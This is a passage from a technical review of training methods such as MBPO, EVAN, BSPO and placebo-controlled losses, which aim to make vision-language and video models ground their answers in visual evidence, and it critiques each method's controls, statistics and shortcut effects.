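MBPO more than halved the share of descriptions that mention an absent object. A model could achieve this by mentioning fewer objects, but the share of mentioned objects that were absent also fell, from 6.9% to 3.6%. The PGD examples clearly helped, but the ordinary questions alone reduced the share of descriptions with an absent object to 9.1%, and they also account for the gain on MMStar. The PGD examples alone didn't improve either general benchmark for this model, though they raised the older Qwen2-VL-7B's MM-Vet score from 57.9 to 59.8.

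The comparison with random noise is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't match the size of the noise to that of the PGD perturbation. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For PGD, they give a step size but no budget, and 20 steps of 4/255 could move a pixel value by up to 80/255. In one example, the original picture shows a dog sticking its head out of a car window. Qwen2-VL-7B described the noisy version as a dog riding in a car. This answer is correct, so it makes a poor rejected example. The model described the PGD version as a dog in a stroller. The advantage of PGD may therefore be only that it produces wrong answers more reliably. A fairer control would keep only the noisy pictures that led to wrong answers.

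Liu, Xiong and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, but all five PGD settings they tested did better than random noise, so the advantage over noise is probably real. The share of Qwen2-VL-7B's descriptions that mentioned an absent object ranged from 4.5% to 7.8% with PGD, compared with 10.2% with random noise. The best result came from 5 steps and the worst from 20, so a longer attack didn't produce better training data.

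The researchers also found that the image information gain of the correct responses rose during training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses might also raise it, because it makes those responses more likely given the real image. The researchers report no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the rejected examples caused the rise.

### Penalising answers to masked pictures

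A PGD picture still shows the peel, so a wrong answer may come from the attack rather than the model's language prior. EVAN, the later system from Liu, Chen and colleagues, uses gradient-guided masks instead. Before training, the researchers masked the pictures for 7,774 of 38,870 questions. During RLVR, the model gives eight responses to each clean picture. If the picture has a masked copy, the 3-billion-parameter model also gives two responses to that copy. EVAN picks one wrong response to the masked copy at random and adds it to the update as if it were a response to the clean picture.

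To keep out odd responses, the added response is used only if it is more likely, given the clean picture, than the least likely of the eight normal responses, and no longer than the longest of them. Its penalty is the smallest absolute advantage among those eight. If seven of the eight are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, while the added response from the masked picture has only −0.38. If four are correct, a wrong normal response and the added response both have an advantage of −1. Training became unstable without this limit on the penalty.

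Only 3,906 of 22,864 candidates passed the filters in the 3B run, which is less than 1% of the roughly 600,000 responses to clean pictures. The researchers then varied the picture behind the added responses. Average accuracy over nine reasoning benchmarks was:

| Source of the added responses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary RLVR) | 50.3% |
| Clean picture | 50.7% |
| Random patches masked | 50.8% |
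| FGSM | 50.8% |
| Whole picture black | 50.9% |
| Guided mask (EVAN) | 51.6% |

Extra responses to clean pictures account for 0.4 points of the 1.3-point gain. Random masks and FGSM did about as well as these extra responses, and only guided masks did noticeably better. EVAN also improved on ordinary RLVR by 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.1 points with Qwen3-VL-8B.

These gaps are small, and the researchers didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. Their 95% intervals of about ±0.2 points for the main results come from sampling answers eight times from the same trained model, so they leave out variation between training runs. The table's other variants have no intervals. Increasing the share of questions with masked copies from 20% to 30% lowered EVAN's average from 51.6% to 50.8%, a change as large as its lead over random masks. About half of that lead comes from a single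 benchmark, We-Math. The gain over ordinary RLVR is more convincing because it appeared in all three models, but repeated runs are needed to confirm the advantage of guided masks over random ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested grounding directly by giving the 3B model altered pictures of familiar objects from *Pixels Versus Priors*. When the picture changed an object's size, accuracy was 85.0% with EVAN and 79.6% with ordinary RLVR. When it changed the colour, which is the case closest to the green banana, EVAN made almost no difference (85.0% compared with 84.6%).

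### Why fixed pixel noise may go stale

Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that FGSM did poorly because the model keeps changing during training, so a perturbation computed for an earlier version soon stops working. The linear approximation shows how this could happen. Let $g^{(0)}$ be the gradient when the perturbation was made and $g^{(t)}$ the gradient after $t$ training steps. The old perturbation now changes the loss by about

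$$\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}\big(g^{(0)}_i\big)\,g^{(t)}_i.$$

If all the entries of the new gradient have the same size and a share $s$ of them have kept their sign, this equals

$$(2s-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i\big|g^{(t)}_i\big|.$$

In the earlier example with invented gradients, a fresh perturbation raised the loss by 1.18. If 90% of the gradient signs still match, the old perturbation raises it by 0.94. At 60% it raises the loss by only 0.24, and at 50% it has no more effect than random noise.

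EVAN's masks were also computed before training, so the choice of patches can become outdated as the model comes to rely on other parts of the picture. But a mask that covers the peel still covers it after the weights change.

The researchers didn't test this explanation, and their measurements suggest another. Before training, FGSM lowered accuracy on the selected questions much further than the masks did. If the wrong answers it caused were very unlikely given the clean picture, the filter may have rejected most of them, leaving little to train on. Testing later versions of the model on the original FGSM pictures would show whether the attack had lost its effect, and counting the responses that passed the filter would test the other explanation.

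MBPO's rejected responses can also become outdated, because the method samples them once, before training. The model may soon stop giving answers like them, and penalising them further would then teach it little.

### Rewards that strengthen shortcuts

Ordinary RLVR rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR through the Lens of Perceptual Uncertainty Collapse*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that this can strengthen shortcuts. They trained a video model with GRPO and tested it at intervals on original videos and on altered copies, in which generated clips on a related subject replaced the segments that justified the answer. For the altered copies, the original answer remained an option, but "None of the above" was now correct. As training went on, the rates at which the model chose the original answer on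 the two sets of videos gradually became more similar, even though that answer was correct only for the original videos.

This is fairly direct evidence of a growing reliance on a shortcut, but if "None of the above" is rarely correct in the training data, some of the change may come from the model learning to avoid that option. Adding an option that describes the new clip would separate these explanations.

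Liang and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty. For a next-token distribution $p$, the entropy is $H=-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)$, which is zero when the model is certain. They averaged it over the tokens of the correct response, with the video ($\bar H^v$) and without it ($\bar H^0$), and took the difference:

$$\bar G=\bar H^0-\bar H^v.$$

Both $\bar H^v$ and $\bar G$ fell during training, so the model became more certain while the video removed less uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the model's confidence came increasingly from the text. But $\bar G$ cannot exceed $\bar H^0$, so it tends to shrink when the response becomes easier to predict from the text. If training lowers $\bar H^0$ from 1.0 to 0.5 and $\bar H^v$ from 0.6 to 0.3, the gap halves from 0.4 to 0.2, yet the video removes 40% of the uncertainty both times. Dividing the gap by $\bar H^0$, much as scaled image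 information gain divides by the blank-image loss, would give a fairer comparison.

In the fixed-answer audit by Jin and colleagues, GRPO did not change how much a model depended on the event's frames, but it made the model answer more often when the video was black. RLVR may therefore make models more likely to answer without evidence while leaving their use of available evidence unchanged. This is only a possible way to reconcile the audit with the result above, because the two studies used different tasks.

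To counter the shortcut, Liang and colleagues changed how much each token contributes to the update. Their method, BSPO, shuffles a random 20% of the frames and measures how much the model's prediction for each token changes. Tokens whose predictions change more get more credit in a correct response, while those whose predictions change less get more of the penalty in a wrong one. BSPO also gives more credit to tokens that agree with a short "principle", which the model writes after comparing its own correct and incorrect responses. Together, the two signals can change a token's weight by at most 20%.

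Averaged over three training runs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.4% on Video-MME with GRPO and 68.2% with BSPO. BSPO scored 65.9% without the shuffled frames and 65.7% without the principles, so either part alone improved little on GRPO. BSPO also made the model better at rejecting the old answer on altered videos. But BSPO chooses the frames to shuffle at random and has no placebo edit, so it may reward sensitivity to any disturbance of the video.

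### Irrelevant cues can raise accuracy too

Earlier work gives a good reason to include a placebo when training on perturbed inputs. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined methods that trained models to be more sensitive to the regions people had marked as relevant to a question. These methods had improved accuracy on VQA-CP, a test whose common answers differ from those in its training data, but training with irrelevant or random regions improved it about as much. The researchers concluded that the methods worked mainly as regularisation, by keeping models from fitting the language priors in the training data too closely. A simpler regulariser that used no marked regions did nearly as well as the best methods.

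The same objection applies to the newer methods, since a gain in accuracy after training on perturbed evidence doesn't show that the evidence mattered. MBPO's random-noise control doesn't resolve this, because the noise differed in size and often left the answer correct. EVAN's random masks are a better control because they cover the same area on the same questions, but guided masks were shown to outperform them with only one training run per variant.

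Jin and colleagues ran the closest control, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find events in videos. They trained one version to prefer the original video to a copy with frames corrupted without regard to where the event was, and another to prefer it to a copy with the event's own frames corrupted. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points in the first version and 6.7 in the second. Corrupting the relevant frames therefore gave no extra gain in accuracy, as Shrestha and colleagues would have predicted.

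The choice of frames did affect evidence dependence, which changed by −0.03 nats per token with the unrelated frames and rose by 0.54 with the event's frames. This rise was mostly a reaction to edits in general. After training with the event's frames, hiding frames away from the event lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.65 nats per token, compared with about zero in the base model.

### Training against a placebo

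Jin and colleagues therefore put the placebo into the training objective. Let $r(x)$ be the log-probability that the model in training gives the correct answer minus the log-probability that the frozen base model gives it. As before, $x_E$ is the video with the event's frames edited, and $x_O$ has as many frames edited elsewhere. Besides black frames, the edits include pixelation, shuffling, shifts in time and frames from another video. For each edit, the loss is

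$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}}=\underbrace{s\big(-\beta[r(x)-r(x_E)]\big)}_{\text{evidence margin}}+\underbrace{s\big(-\beta[r(x_O)-r(x_E)]\big)}_{\text{placebo contrast}}+\underbrace{\max\big(0,\;d_O-1.25\,d_O^{\mathrm{base}}-0.10\big)}_{\text{placebo bound}},$$

where $s(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $d_O$ is the placebo drop per token. The full objective also includes the ordinary loss on the correct answer, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.

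Suppose the answer has 18 tokens and the base model's placebo drop is −0.06. The next table compares the base model with two invented models, for which an edit lowers $r$ by 20 nats:

| Model | Evidence margin | Placebo contrast | Placebo bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Loses confidence after any edit | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Loses confidence only when the event is edited | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

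The evidence margin alone can't distinguish the two invented models. The contrast can, but it still allows a strong response to the placebo edit. For example, if the evidence edit lowers $r$ by 40 nats and the placebo edit lowers it by 10, the margin and the contrast are both below 0.05. The bound rules out this case.

The trained models behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. These results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with changes measured from the base model:

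| Training | Accuracy (points) | Evidence dependence (nats per token) | Placebo drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +9.4 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Evidence margin | +6.7 | +0.54 | 1.65 |
| Margin and contrast | −3.8 | +2.05 | 0.49 |
| Margin, contrast and bound | +4.4 | +1.63 | 0.01 |

The rise of 1.63 is large compared with the base model's evidence dependence of only about 0.2, and it is about seven times the 0.23 that the researchers allow for differences between training runs. When the trained model generated its own answers, hiding the event lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 8.7%, while hiding other frames did not lower it.

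Much of what the trained model learned was when to decline to answer. Nearly all of the rise in evidence dependence came from the answer's formatting tags and its first token, which commits the model to giving a time or refusing. The time tokens contributed only 0.07. Refusing to locate a hidden event is sensible, but it isn't the same as reading the times more carefully from the frames. When the researchers forced the models to give an interval, hiding the event still lowered the trained model's score by 15 points more than hiding other frames did, relative to the base model, compared with 5 points for ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the margins only to the time tokens raised evidence dependence on those tokens by 3.17, with a similar gain in accuracy.

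The training might also have taught the model to react to edits in particular places, whatever the question asked. To check, Jin and colleagues used videos with two annotated events and scored the interval of the first event while asking about the second. Hiding the second event should then hurt a model more if it follows the question. Relative to the base models, the effect reversed in ten of eleven models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two of its public descendants. In models trained from VideoChat-R1, it shrank by half to two-thirds but didn't reverse. Evidence dependence also rose clearly when the test scrambled patches within the event's frames, an edit never used in training, but it rose only slightly with noise and blur.

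The higher dependence came with a smaller accuracy gain, 5 points less than ordinary fine-tuning achieved with the same 2,400 examples. On QVHighlights, a second set of videos, the placebo-controlled objective added nothing to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning added 6.8 points. Raising the weight $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1 increased the accuracy gain on the original benchmark from 2 points to 7 but halved the rise in evidence dependence.

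Combining the placebo-controlled loss with reinforcement learning worked better. GRPO with a reward for overlap gained about 16 points but left evidence dependence unchanged. Adding a small amount of the placebo-controlled loss preserved that gain and raised evidence dependence by about 0.9 nats per token. On QVHighlights, accuracy stayed within a point of that of GRPO alone.
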